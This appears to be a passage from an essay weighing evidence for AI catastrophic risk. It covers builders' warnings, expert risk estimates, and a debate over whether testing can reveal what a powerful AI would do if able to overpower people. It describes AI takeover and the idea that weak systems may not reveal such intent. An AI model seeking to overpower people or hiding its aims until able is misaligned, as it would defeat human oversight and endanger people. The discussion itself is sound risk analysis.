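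Some of the people building AI also warn that it could be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk, who runs another AI company, saying something similar. No collider physicist talked like that about his own machine. But Transformer argues that companies use the danger to present themselves as the responsible people who should build AI first. If so, they might give the warning whether or not they had good grounds for it, which makes it weaker evidence than if it could only hurt them. The estimates of scientists without a company to promote are better evidence. Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Hinton has put the chance that AI kills everyone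 above 50%.

The builders' decision to continue also doesn't show that they secretly think AI is safe, because a company that believed in the danger might continue too. Musk, for example, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him.

There is also no settled theory to check the claim against. Cosmologists could test the astronomers' argument with equations that physicists had used for decades, and Giddings and Mangano could work out what a black hole would do to a white dwarf. Nobody can similarly calculate what goals a training method will give an AI more capable than any that exists. Asking for an independent recalculation, the check that moved the schoolteacher's estimate most, therefore achieves little. The 25% and the 0.12% are both judgments. Ord and colleagues' formula accounts for the chance that a safety argument is wrong, but there is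 no detailed safety argument here to apply it to.

People can test each new AI system, but they disagree about what the tests can show. Mechanize's founders expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable. At some of them it would be like Microsoft, which is hard to control but can't take over the world. They therefore expect problems to appear while people can still correct them, as happened with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares think the tests that matter can't be run in advance, because an AI too weak to overpower people can't show what it would do if it could. They say the first AI strong enough would have to be safe on the first try. Until such an AI exists, a long series of reassuring tests would look much the same whichever side is right.
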